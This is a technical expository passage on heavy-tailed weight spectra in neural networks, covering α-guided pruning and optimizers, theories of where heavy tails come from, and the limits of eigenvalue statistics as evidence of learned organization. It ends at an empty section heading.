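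In the 1,600 by 400 example from the first section, the outlier is at 7 and the smallest eigenvalues are near 0.25. By the formula, deleting the outlier would do about 28 times as much damage as deleting one of the smallest, even if the curvature were the same in both directions. So if deleting the largest singular values harms a network most, that is weak evidence that they hold the learned information. A fair control would make changes of equal size elsewhere in the matrix and compare the damage.

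In Pythia, Staats and colleagues found that deleting the smallest singular values from the Up- and Down-Projections did more harm than deleting intermediate ones. Size can't explain this, because deleting the smallest values changes the weights least. The network must therefore be unusually sensitive in those directions, which fits their overlap with the layer's inputs. More generally, Staats and colleagues report that deleting singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range raised perplexity much more than deleting values inside it. The random baseline therefore helps identify parts of a matrix that the network depends on, at both ends of the spectrum.

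Small singular values are not always useful, though. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2023), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow studied image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. They removed small singular values and reduced the large ones, which noise had inflated, and the networks then generalized better. Deleting the same part of the spectrum can therefore help one network and harm another. The effect probably depends on the type of layer and on what the network had to memorize, neither of which can be determined from the spectrum.

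### Pruning and learning rates guided by α

Several methods use α to decide how to treat each layer of a network. TempBalance (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, 2023) sets each layer's learning rate during training. AlphaPruning (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, *AlphaPruning*, 2024) sets the share of weights to remove from each layer of a language model. Both treat a layer with a large α as less well trained, so TempBalance gives it a higher learning rate and AlphaPruning removes more of its weights.

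Both use a simple linear rule. If r is the ordinary rate, layer i receives

r_i = r · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(α_i − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)],

where α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest values in the network, and s₁ and s₂ set how far the rates may spread. Suppose that three layers have an α of 2, 3 and 5, the ordinary learning rate is 0.1, and s₁ and s₂ are 0.5 and 1.5. The layers then receive rates of 0.05, 0.083 and 0.15. For pruning, r is adjusted so that the whole model loses the intended share of its weights.

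Zhou and colleagues found that TempBalance gave image classifiers higher test accuracy than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It also did better than a tuned penalty on the spectral norm, a useful control for whether limiting the size of the weights is enough. But the penalty changes the loss function, whereas TempBalance changes the learning rates. The closest simple alternative would keep TempBalance's rule for setting learning rates and replace α with a layer's position or its norm.

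AlphaPruning's main baseline removes the same share of weights from every layer. AlphaPruning outperforms this baseline by a large margin when most of the weights are removed, and Lu and colleagues report usable results for LLaMA-7B after removing 80%. They also tried other statistics in the same rule and found that those describing the shape of the spectrum worked better than norms. This is evidence that α contains information that the size of the weights does not.

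However, uniform pruning is easy to beat without using eigenvalues. OWL, a method Yin, Wu and colleagues published in 2023, sets each layer's pruning rate from its share of unusually important weights, judged by the size of each weight and of its inputs. When 70% of the weights were removed, OWL lowered perplexity by about 61 points compared with uniform pruning by a standard method. So most of the gain over uniform pruning is available without any theory of heavy tails. AlphaPruning's contribution is whatever it adds to rules like OWL, plus the practical advantage of needing no data.

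A gain from α-guided pruning does not by itself show that α measures organization. Pruning by α can beat uniform pruning as long as α is related to how much damage each layer can tolerate. If the early layers of a model were the most sensitive and also had the smallest α because of their shape, pruning by α would protect the right layers, but so would pruning by depth. This is realistic because α depends on a matrix's shape even before training, and because Haink found that the steepest directions of the loss are concentrated in the deeper layers of the networks in that study. Randomly exchanging the values of α among layers of the same type and shape would be a good test. If the gain survived, it would not depend on the α values of individual layers.

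The pruning experiments of Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that α is useful as more than a substitute for the shape of the matrix. Correcting for shape usually improved their results, though the benefit depended on the size of the windows. If α were useful only as a substitute for shape, the correction should have made the results worse.

The linear rule's success is also limited as evidence, because the rule uses only where each layer's α falls between the smallest and largest. Layers with an α of 4, 6 and 10 would receive the same learning rates as layers with 2, 3 and 5. These methods therefore can't test whether α = 2 is ideal, or whether an α of 10 means that a layer has learned almost nothing. They support using α to compare layers within a model, but an auditor needs more than that to judge a model on its own.

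### Making the updates heavier-tailed

HTMuon uses the theory more directly, by changing training so that the weights develop heavier tails. It modifies Muon, an optimizer for large language models. At each step, Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its singular values to 1, so every direction receives an update of the same size. Pang and colleagues argue that this suppresses heavy tails in the weights and gives too much influence to directions that are mostly noise.

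HTMuon instead raises each singular value to a small power, usually 0.125. If two singular values are 100 and 1, ordinary gradient descent with momentum keeps the ratio of 100 to 1, Muon changes it to 1 to 1, and HTMuon changes it to about 1.8 to 1, so HTMuon's updates are only slightly more uneven than Muon's. If the original singular values follow a power law with α = 2, the formula Pang and colleagues derive gives the modified update an α of 9. That is a light tail by the standards used for weight matrices, but it is heavier than in Muon's updates, which have no tail because their singular values are all equal.

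Pang and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models of four sizes and measured their perplexity. To save time on the largest model, they used HTMuon in place of Muon only at every fifth step.

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

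Muon is a strong baseline, and HTMuon was better in every row. The gain was 3% to 4% for the two smallest models and 1% for the largest, but only 0.1%, or 0.02 points, for the 350-million-parameter model. That small difference is not convincing because the main comparisons don't include the spread between runs. The billion-parameter model also averaged 41.1% on seven tests of common-sense reasoning with HTMuon, compared with 40.0% with Muon. On image classifiers, HTMuon improved on Muon by 0.14 to 0.31 percentage points.

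The extra computation offsets part of the benefit. A faster version that applies the correction every fifth step took about 6% longer than Muon to train the smallest model, but it reached Muon's final perplexity in 0.64 hours, compared with 0.67 for Muon.

As intended, most layers had a smaller α with HTMuon than with Muon. To test whether heavier tails alone are enough, Pang and colleagues built a version that replaces the update's singular values with a fixed, steadily decreasing sequence. This version also lowered α and beat Muon, though not HTMuon, so the exact sizes of the singular values are not essential to the gain. But the fixed sequence still gives the largest updates to the leading directions and the smallest to those that Pang and colleagues consider noisy. Better handling of noise could therefore improve the model and produce heavier tails as a side effect.

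The HTMuon paper motivates its method by reporting that COSMOS, another variant of Muon, produced a smaller average α (heavier tails) and lower perplexity than Muon. But the margins in the paper's later comparison imply a perplexity of about 28.95 for COSMOS at 60 million parameters and 22.29 at 135 million, slightly worse than the 28.80 and 22.23 given for Muon. If the later figures are the better tuned ones, COSMOS too had heavier tails than Muon without being more accurate.

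HTMuon also lowered the spectral and Frobenius norms of the layers, which Pang and colleagues count as a further sign of good generalization. This makes it harder to tell what α measures, because the smaller norms could also explain the lower perplexity. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to match the norms of the Muon and HTMuon models, for example by adjusting weight decay, and check whether the model with the smaller α still had the lower perplexity.

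## Explanations of where heavy tails come from

Smaller batches, larger learning rates and changes to the optimizer can all thicken the tail of a weight spectrum. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms. Random batches may repeatedly multiply the weights until some grow very large. A few large steps towards the target may push eigenvalues out of the bulk without any randomness. The tail may also come from structure in the network and its data, regardless of the details of the training steps. The cause matters because a tail that came only from noisy batches would be poor evidence of learning.

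### Noise that multiplies the weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as wx. With a learning rate η and one example per batch, the update is

w ← w − η(wx − y)x = (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

For a linear model with one weight w, trained on squared error with learning rate η, the SGD update has the form w ← a·w + b, with a = 1 − ηx² and b = ηxy. Both a and b are random because each step uses a new example (x, y). Most discussions of noise in SGD concern b, which shifts the weight, but a multiplies the weight, so a run of steps with |a| above 1 makes it grow exponentially until smaller values of |a| shrink it again.

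Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that such a recursion can settle into a distribution with a power-law tail. Suppose that the probability of |w| exceeding a large t is C·t^(−k). For large weights b hardly matters, so after one more step this probability is the average of C·(t/|a|)^(−k), which equals C·t^(−k) · E|a|^k, where E denotes the average over examples. The distribution stays the same only if

E|a|^k = 1.

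The positive solution k is the tail exponent. It exists if |a| sometimes exceeds 1 but ln|a| is negative on average, so that the weights usually shrink.

If the input x has a standard normal distribution, which has no power-law tail, E|a|² is 1 − 2η + 3η². This equals 1 when η is 2/3, so the exponent is 2 and doubling t divides the probability by four. Lowering η to about 0.38 raises the exponent to 4, so doubling t divides the probability by sixteen. Averaging over two examples per batch also thins the tail, raising the exponent from 2 to about 3.7 at η = 2/3.

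*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) extends this analysis to many weights and to other optimizers, including Adam. For linear regression with SGD, it proves that the weights have a heavy-tailed stationary distribution whenever the inputs can take any value. A light tail requires restricted inputs and a small enough learning rate.

Heavy-tailed noise in *b* would also produce heavy-tailed weights, but measurements disagree on whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four methods and found noise with much lighter tails than even a power law with exponent 10. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in a small GPT-style model trained on web text. The multiplicative mechanism works in either case,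 because *a* can produce the heavy tail even if the gradient noise is light-tailed. In the language-model experiment, the noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, and Hodgkinson and Mahoney's continuous-time analysis gives heavy tails for noise of that kind even when it is Gaussian.

The larger difficulty is that Hodgkinson and Mahoney's theorems describe how far the weights stray over a long run at a fixed learning rate, whereas a spectrum describes the eigenvalues of one matrix at one moment. If all the weights in a matrix grow in proportion, their norm can follow a power law over time while α stays the same.

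Independent, heavy-tailed entries would produce a tail that survives the shuffled control, but trained matrices lack such entries. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* raises this objection and adds that Kesten's mechanism, as studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

This objection doesn't rule out every version of the noise account. In linear regression with several outputs, each step multiplies the weights of all the outputs by the same random matrix. A large fluctuation therefore affects every output along the same input direction, creating a correlation that shuffling would destroy. Whether this produces a power-law spectrum without heavy-tailed entries is still an open problem.

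### Tails from a few large steps

In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) remove batch noise by computing every update from the whole training set. They use 2,000 inputs, each with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates. A "teacher" function computes the labels from each input's position along one fixed direction, and a "student" network with 1,500 hidden units learns to imitate it. They train the student's first layer and then fit the second by ridge regression, a penalized form of linear regression.

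With ordinary gradient descent, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the first layer's spectrum almost unchanged, but one step at a learning rate of 2,000 creates an outlier. The outlier's singular vector tends to align with the teacher's direction. Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, creates an outlier at a learning rate of only 0.1.

Adam needs a much smaller learning rate because its first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. The first gradient is nearly rank one, meaning it is close to one output direction multiplied by one input direction, and its matrix of signs is nearly rank one too. An exactly rank-one 1,500 by 1,000 matrix of +1s and −1s has a single nonzero singular value of √(1,500 × 1,000), or about 1,225. Moving every weight by just 0.1 in this pattern therefore adds a component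 with a singular value of about 122, while the largest singular value of the random starting matrix is only about 70. The component is this large because the small changes to individual weights are coordinated.

As training continues, the outlier spreads into a tail. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.2, the bulk began to decay after 5 steps and a heavy tail began to form by step 50. At a learning rate of 1, the tail appeared within 10 steps. Kothapalli and colleagues report that it took 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01, the tail had not appeared by step 10,000 but had by step one million.

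The mathematical support is uneven. Kothapalli and colleagues prove that a large enough first Adam step creates an outlier. They observe the later spreading but do not prove it, and they attribute it to interactions between the outlier and the bulk. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) claims a proof of the later stage in an idealized Gaussian setting, but explicitly does not claim that arbitrary Adam gradients must produce heavy tails. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) studies how many steps the tail takes to form. It points out that two runs can develop tails at steps 5 and 190 and still finish with similar exponents, so the final α doesn't indicate how the tail formed.

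Kothapalli and colleagues also trained two ordinary image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, with full batches. Some layers had heavy tails after only 10 Adam steps, long before the training loss was low. A heavy tail therefore doesn't by itself mean that a layer is well trained.

In the student network, a smaller α was associated with better generalization for Adam learning rates between 0.01 and 1, where the Hill estimate of α was between 2 and 2.5. At learning rates above 100, α fell below 1.8 but the network generalized no better. For a pure noise matrix of the same shape, a Hill estimate from the larger half of the eigenvalues is about 2.45, so most of the range associated with better generalization is close to the value for an untrained layer.

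### Whether the tail points at the target

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained one network in four ways, from the same starting weights and with a similar teacher. This time they trained both layers.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Final spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | Bulk unchanged | 0.364 |
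| SGD | 0.1 | Bulk unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy-tailed | 0.211 |

The network with the heavy tail had the lowest test error, but most of the improvement came with a single outlier. The error fell by 0.131 between the two SGD runs and by another 0.027 with Adam, and part of that second drop may be due to the change of optimizer rather than the tail.

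The second row also shows that batch noise is not enough to produce a heavy tail. This is consistent with the multiplicative account, which also predicts a lighter tail at a small learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove that a wide enough network trained by full-batch gradient descent with small steps can fit its training data without changing the limiting shape of its bulk. The weights barely move, as in the lazy regime.

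To find out when a heavy tail helps, Wang and colleagues used a teacher that depends on five directions in the input. They compared those directions with the space spanned by the eigenvectors of the 100 largest eigenvalues, which contains the tail in the Adam network. The directions aligned strongly with this space under Adam and less strongly under gradient descent or SGD, and the Adam network generalized best. They conclude that a heavy tail helps only if its directions align with the features the teacher depends on.

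Wang and colleagues also give a counterexample, a network whose weights have a heavy-tailed spectrum after SGD training but whose R² is −0.48, meaning that it predicts worse than always guessing the average label. A heavy tail is also easy to create without training, by drawing the starting weights from a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. The experiments show that a heavy tail is not sufficient for good generalization. They do not support the paper's stronger claim that they rule out a causal relationship between the two, because a heavy tail in the right directions might still contribute.

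The alignment test requires the singular vectors and the teacher's directions, so α can't replace it.

### Heavy spectra from ordinary entries

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, by Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, doesn't follow individual steps. It treats training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the random starting distribution, with a "temperature" that sets how much the second goal counts. From this it derives a distribution for feature matrices, which describe how the network represents its training examples. To obtain a spectrum, it models the joint density of the N eigenvalues as

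q(λ₁, …, λ_N) ∝ ∏ e^(−V(λᵢ)) · ∏ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

where the second product runs over all pairs. The function V limits where each eigenvalue can lie. The second product is zero when two eigenvalues coincide, so it makes them repel one another, and κ sets the strength of the repulsion. At κ = 0, the eigenvalues are independent. At κ = N, they repel as they do in an ordinary random matrix.

If κ grows without limit as the matrix grows, the weight spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. If κ stays finite, the spectrum belongs to the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) family, whose spectra have no upper edge. The family has two main parameters, κ and a ratio γ that corresponds to the ratio of columns to rows in the Marchenko–Pastur law. Physicists use "high temperature" to mean weak repulsion, which is unrelated to the training temperature.

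The paper links κ to how much freedom the eigenvectors have. More rigid structure leaves fewer pairs of eigenvalues that repel, and κ is smaller. For example, a matrix made of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, each 10 by 10, has N = 10,000. If it is symmetric with no other structure, κ is 10,000. If its eigenvectors factor into one part for the blocks and one for the positions within them, κ is about 100. If all the blocks off the diagonal are zero, κ is about 9, and if the whole matrix is diagonal, κ is 0.

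For feature matrices, the density has a true power-law tail with exponent

1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1).

With γ = 0.5, this is 3 when κ is 4 and 2 when κ is 2. This account does not require heavy-tailed entries, so it agrees with trained networks on this point, unlike the version of the noise account with independent entries.

The paper names three sources of heavy tails. The first is correlation in the data, which the features can inherit. The second is a falling temperature, which lets training pull the features further from their random start. The third, which κ describes, is reduced eigenvector entropy, meaning that the network's structure restricts the directions the eigenvectors can take.

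As evidence, the paper fits the family to a dense layer of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. The fits reproduce the five main phases, with infinite κ for the first three and values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 as the tails get heavier. All the networks had a training loss below 0.01, so the large-batch ones are less likely to have failed to converge. But a good fit from a flexible family doesn't show what caused the spectrum. Small batches may have reduced κ by creating structure, or noise may have produced spectra that HTMP also fits.

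### Inheritance from the data

The covariance matrices of many data sets, including CIFAR-10 and large text collections, have eigenvalues that roughly follow a power law. A network that passes these correlations on to its features can inherit a heavy tail from the data.

The mathematics resembles that of multiplying two random numbers. Suppose Y exceeds a large z with probability z^(−2), and X is independently 1 or 3 with equal chance. The product XY then exceeds z with probability ½(1 + 9)z^(−2), or 5z^(−2), so multiplying by X changes the constant but not the exponent. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* applies an analogous result to matrices. If the covariance has a power-law tail and the other factor in the feature matrix has a light enough tail, the features have the same tail exponent as the covariance.

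VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models trained on the same photographs have very different tail exponents α. If heavy tails were only inherited from the data, the exponent would be the same across architectures. However, differences in matrix shape and unreliable fits at large α may exaggerate the contrast.

The covariance in the paper's derivation comes from the labels, whereas the usual explanation attributes heavy tails to correlations in natural images. With ten classes and the standard coding of labels, that covariance matrix has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, too few for a long power-law tail. The inheritance result still holds for any feature matrix of the required product form, but the derivation doesn't show that image correlations enter an ordinary classifier through such a product.

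### In what sense the weight spectrum is heavy

The power law above applies to features, and the weights have a different tail. In the model, the final layer must turn the features into the labels, so it needs large weights where the features are small. The weight spectrum is roughly the reciprocal of the feature spectrum, and its upper tail corresponds to the smallest feature eigenvalues. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, write this tail as

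ρ(x) ∝ x^(κ/(2γ) − 1 + κ/2) · e^(−βx),

where β sets the scale. The exponential eventually dominates, so the distribution is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense of probability theory. It is heavy only in comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur law, because it has no upper edge and can decline slowly over a long range.

With γ = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, for example, the formula becomes x^(−0.85) · e^(−0.1x). The density falls by a factor of 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, and by a factor of 5 between 10 and 20. Over that range, the spectrum of a matrix with a few hundred eigenvalues could easily pass for a power law. Between 100 and 200, the density falls by a factor of about 40,000. This cut-off is consistent with the finding that a truncated power law describes some trained layers better than a plain one.

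The two HTMP papers describe the effect of κ in opposite ways because they scale the spectrum differently. Wilson and colleagues write that a larger κ makes the tail heavier, while in the 2025 paper a smaller κ does. Wilson and colleagues hold β fixed, so the average eigenvalue (κ/(2γβ) if the spectrum starts at zero) rises with κ. The 2025 paper rescales the spectrum so that the average is 1. The exponential then becomes e^(−κx/(2γ)), which decays more slowly when κ is small. A larger κ thus gives larger eigenvalues in absolute terms but fewer that are large relative to the average. Comparing values of κ therefore requires knowing which scale they refer to.

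Wilson and colleagues fitted the family to the final layers of ResNet50 and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. During training, κ stayed nearly constant in the image classifiers but rose in the Pythia models.

### Separating the causes

The mechanisms make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter removes one ingredient.

| Proposed cause | Needs extreme individual weights? | Tail with full batches? | Tail with uncorrelated inputs? |
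|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative noise | Yes, if the entries are independent | No | Yes |
| Large gradient steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlated inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Restricted eigenvectors | No | Yes | Yes |

The student network of Kothapalli and colleagues developed a heavy tail even with full batches and uncorrelated inputs, so neither batch noise nor input correlations are necessary. Either could still contribute in ordinary training, where both are present. Large gradient steps and restricted eigenvectors have the same predictions in the table. The two explanations may be compatible, since coordinated steps could create the structure that κ summarizes.

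If several causes can produce the same tail, its exponent isn't enough to identify the cause. An α of 2.5 might come from weight directions aligned with the target, from correlations in the inputs or from noisy updates, and only the first would show that the layer had learned something about its task. The shuffled control helps to detect tails caused by extreme weights, but it can't distinguish between the other causes because they all affect how the weights are arranged.

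A better control would train copies of a network from the same starting weights and separately compare full batches with small ones, original inputs with inputs whose correlations have been removed, and true labels with randomly permuted ones. The batch comparison would keep the learning rate and number of updates the same. If the tail disappeared with full batches, batch noise would be the likely cause. If it disappeared when the inputs were uncorrelated, it would likely be inherited from the inputs. If it survived both changes but vanished with permuted labels, it would depend on the relation between inputs and labels, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to detect.

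A tail might also survive with permuted labels, because a network can memorize them. The experimenter should then compare the singular vectors as well as α across copies of the network trained on the same data in different batch orders. Directions that help with the task should recur from copy to copy and improve accuracy on new examples. The accuracy test is needed because multiplicative noise is strongest in the directions where the inputs vary most, and those would recur too.

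## What a spectrum can and cannot show about organization

An experimenter who can retrain a network can find out whether its heavy tail depends on the task. Someone who has only the finished weights must argue from the spectrum, and the argument could aim at three different conclusions:

- Detection: a weight matrix contains organization, meaning structure that training put there and that the network's performance depends on.
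- Measurement: one matrix contains more organization than another, or a definite amount of it.
- Identification: the organization has a particular function, such as recognizing faces.

Martin and Mahoney's phases are about detecting whether a layer has learned something, while ranking models by α treats it as a measure of how much they have learned. These two uses need separate tests, because a statistic might detect learning without showing how much has occurred.

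### Learning that looks like noise

The spectrum shows no sign of learning when a student network learns to imitate a random teacher perfectly. The student ends up with the teacher's random weights, apart from changes that don't matter, such as the order of its units, so its spectrum looks like noise both before and after training. Thamm and colleagues argue this without reporting an experiment, but the conclusion follows from the setup.

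Subtracting the starting weights would not help here, although it revealed the learned changes in a lazily trained network. If the student's starting weights and the teacher's weights are independent noise with variance σ², their difference is noise with variance 2σ², whose spectrum follows the same law. Only a comparison with the teacher's weights would reveal the learning.

The student looks random because the teacher's behaviour has no regularities that a shorter description could capture. Similarly, a well-compressed file looks like random digits because compression has removed the repetition, even though every digit matters. A spectrum departs from the random baseline when many weights share a pattern, a form of repetition, so its sensitivity to learning depends on the task. Thamm and colleagues think the method works well for image classification because the rule in the images fits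 into a matrix with only a few nonzero singular values. They leave open how far it extends to other tasks.

Less extreme cases occur in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues trained two networks whose bulk stayed the same, yet their R² values of 0.64 and 0.61 show that they had learned a good deal about the target. The proof for full-batch gradient descent explains how this can happen. As the network gets wider, the distance the weights move grows at most as the square root of the width, while the size of the random starting matrix grows in proportion to the width, so in a wide network the learned part is too small to change the shape of the bulk.

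### How strong a pattern must be

A pattern produces an outlier only above the BBP threshold. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) also calculate how accurately an analyst can recover the pattern above this threshold. We divide W by √N, let the noise have variance 1, and add a pattern θuvᵀ, where v is an input direction, u is an output direction and θ² corresponds to the variance β in the earlier example.

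With four times as many rows as columns, a pattern with θ² = 1 is at twice the threshold of 0.5 and produces an outlier at 2.5, just past the bulk's edge at 2.25. In the 1,600 by 400 matrix, that gap is about 16 times the typical fluctuation of the edge, so the pattern would be easy to detect. Recovering it is harder, because the squared overlap between the true direction and the one computed from the matrix is 0.6 on the input side and 0.375 on the output side.

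The threshold applies to each pattern separately, so whether the same amount of learning produces outliers depends on how the network divides it among patterns. One pattern with θ² = 4 produces an outlier at about 5.3. Ten perpendicular patterns with θ² = 0.4 each have the same total squared size but produce no outliers.

The threshold also depends on the noise. Some networks start from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. A pattern of any strength θ added to a large square matrix of this kind produces an outlier at a singular value of (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2. With θ = 0.1, the outlier is at 1.05, which stands out because all but a few of the other singular values are at 1. In a square matrix of independent noise with the same average eigenvalue, θ would have to exceed 1 to produce an outlier.

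These formulas assume that the pattern has no relation to the noise. Training breaks this assumption because each update depends on the current weights. The threshold is therefore only a rough guide to real networks.

Within those limits, an analyst who knows the noise variance can calculate θ² from the position of an outlier. With a noise variance of 1, an outlier at 2.5 implies a pattern with θ² = 1. Near the edge, a small error in the noise variance changes the result considerably. If the analyst set the variance at 1.1, the same outlier would imply a θ² of about 0.68. Even an accurate θ² measures only the pattern's size in the weights, and the network may depend much more on a small pattern than on a large one.

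### Different functions with the same spectrum

Rotating a matrix on either side does not change its spectrum, because the spectrum leaves out directions. Suppose that a layer has two inputs, a useful signal and sensor noise, and multiplies the signal by 3 and the noise by 0.5. After a quarter turn of the input axes, the layer multiplies the noise by 3 and the signal by 0.5. The eigenvalues, which are the squares of these factors, are 9 and 0.25 in both cases.

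If someone applied a random rotation to one trained layer and left the others alone, the next layer would receive scrambled inputs and the network's accuracy would almost certainly collapse. But α, the stable rank, the norms and every other statistic based on eigenvalues would not change. A 1,600 by 400 matrix has 640,000 weights but only 400 eigenvalues, and what the layer does depends largely on information that the eigenvalues leave out.

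Randomly rotating an organized layer preserves its spectrum, but the layer no longer supports the network's performance. Eigenvalues alone therefore can't identify how a layer is organized, or prove that it is organized at all. Any case for using them to detect organization has to rest on experience with ordinary training, which doesn't apply random rotations. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a heavy tail helped when its directions aligned with those of the target, so the tail could be a useful sign wherever training usually produces that alignment.

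### Different spectra with the same function

One function can also have many spectra. Rescaling whole layers, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did, leaves α unchanged, but rescaling single units can change it. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying one unit's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output. If the layer has two units and both eigenvalues are 1, this rescaling changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1.

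Rescaling a layer's weights can change α substantially, even without training. An untrained 400 by 400 layer that starts as an orthogonal matrix has eigenvalues that are all 1. If the incoming weights of each unit k are divided by √k and its outgoing weights are multiplied by √k, the layer's eigenvalues become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/400, a power law with α = 2. Prakash and Martin call this value ideal, even though the layer has learned nothing. The shuffled control would not expose the problem, because shuffling mixes large and small weights across the rows and removes most of the tail.

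Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, restricts this freedom during training because it favours units whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal squared length. If both squared lengths are 1, rescaling the unit by 10 raises their total from 2 to 100.01, and weight decay pushes the total back down. An analyst could remove the ambiguity by balancing every ReLU unit this way before computing the spectrum. Networks that differed only in the scale of their units would then have the same α.

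### Heavy tails without useful learning

A heavy tail can also appear when a layer has learned nothing useful. It can come from a heavy-tailed distribution of individual weights or from a few oversized ones, but shuffling the weights usually reveals these causes. Wang and colleagues' heavy-tailed counterexample had a test loss of 1.48, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the four networks in their main comparison.

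Memorized labels are harder to rule out, because memorizing them could also broaden a spectrum. Suppose a linear layer has many outputs with random target values, so there is no rule to learn, and its inputs vary with standard deviations of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 in three perpendicular directions. A least-squares fit typically has weights in the ratio 1:2:4 along these directions, because small inputs need large weights to produce a given output. The eigenvalues scale with the squares of the weights, so they are roughly in the ratio 1:4:16.

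Real images vary by very different amounts in hundreds of directions, so memorizing random labels for them could spread a weight spectrum over a wide range. Training may stop before the network fits the directions with the least variation, which would limit this effect. Shuffling the weights would not reveal that memorization caused the spread, because the spread depends on how the weights are arranged.

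### How easily power laws arise

A good power-law fit would not establish that a spectrum follows a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes the fitting method that WeightWatcher is based on. In artificial samples of about 100 values, the paper's test could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal or an exponential.

Clauset and colleagues then tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, including earthquakes, book sales and the populations of cities. They ruled out a power law for seven. The other 17 were consistent with a power law but usually also with other curves, and only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave convincing evidence for a power law. They also found that reliably locating the start of the tail takes about 1,000 observations within the tail. The GPT matrices with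 768 eigenvalues have fewer than that in the whole spectrum.

How much the tail's exact form matters depends on the claim. Clauset and colleagues accept that knowing a tail is heavy is enough for some purposes, whereas an argument about its cause may require the exact form. Detection requires only a clear departure from the baseline. Martin and Mahoney's proposal that trained layers belong to a particular class of random matrices requires more than such a departure, and the dispute over the power-law form bears directly on it.

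Even a true power law can have an uninteresting cause. Suppose that each of many quantities has an exponential tail, exceeding x with probability e^(−rx), and that the rate r varies from one quantity to the next. If r is exponentially distributed with mean 1, averaging e^(−rx) over r gives a probability of 1/(1 + x) that a randomly chosen quantity exceeds x. The density is 1/(1 + x)², which has a power-law tail with α = 2. Mixing light-tailed quantities of different scales is therefore enough to produce a power law, and pooling eigenvalues from layers or units with different scales should have a similar effect.

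According to Physics World's *Pondering the power law*, some physicists reason that if two phenomena as different as earthquakes and measles outbreaks follow a power law with the same exponent, similar dynamics must drive both. This reasoning worked well for phase transitions, where seemingly unrelated systems change phase in the same manner. Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter, whose critique in *Science* prompted the article, doubted that it would work as well elsewhere.

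Neural networks are a weak candidate for this kind of argument. Exponents agree across different phase transitions, but α differs between the layers of a trained network and between architectures trained on the same photographs, so there is no common exponent to explain.

### Disorder is not the opposite of organization

Entropy measures disorder, and the entropy of a matrix's spectrum is near its maximum when the weights are noise. The distance from this maximum is a poor measure of organization, because it can be large even when the matrix's structure is very simple. For example, if every weight in a 1,600 by 400 matrix is 1, one eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is 400 and the other 399 are zero. This matrix is about as far from noise as a matrix can be, yet "every weight is 1" describes all its structure.

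Physicists who wanted to measure complexity faced the same difficulty. In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a measure called statistical complexity, the amount of information about the past that an observer must keep to predict the future as well as possible. Tosses of a fair coin have maximum entropy, but their statistical complexity is zero because past tosses don't help predict the next one. For the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, which has no randomness, it is one bit because the observer has to remember only which digit came last.

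Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced in 1996, is the length of a concise description of a system's regularities, leaving out whatever counts as random. It is low both for pure noise and for the matrix of ones, and high only for systems with many different regularities. It fits Weaver's idea of organized complexity much better than entropy does.

Heavy-tailed self-regularization also places the best layers between two extremes, near α = 2, with random layers at larger α and overfitted layers at smaller α. That makes α a more plausible measure of organization than entropy, but this similarity doesn't show that α measures complexity.

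Both complexity measures also depend on what we choose to predict, or which regularities we decide matter, before calculating anything. For example, the effective complexity of the student of the random teacher is high if its exact weights count as regularities, because a full description of them is very long, but close to zero if they count as noise. For a neural network, the task could settle the choice, but we can't determine the task from the eigenvalues.

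### Predicting a pattern without the details

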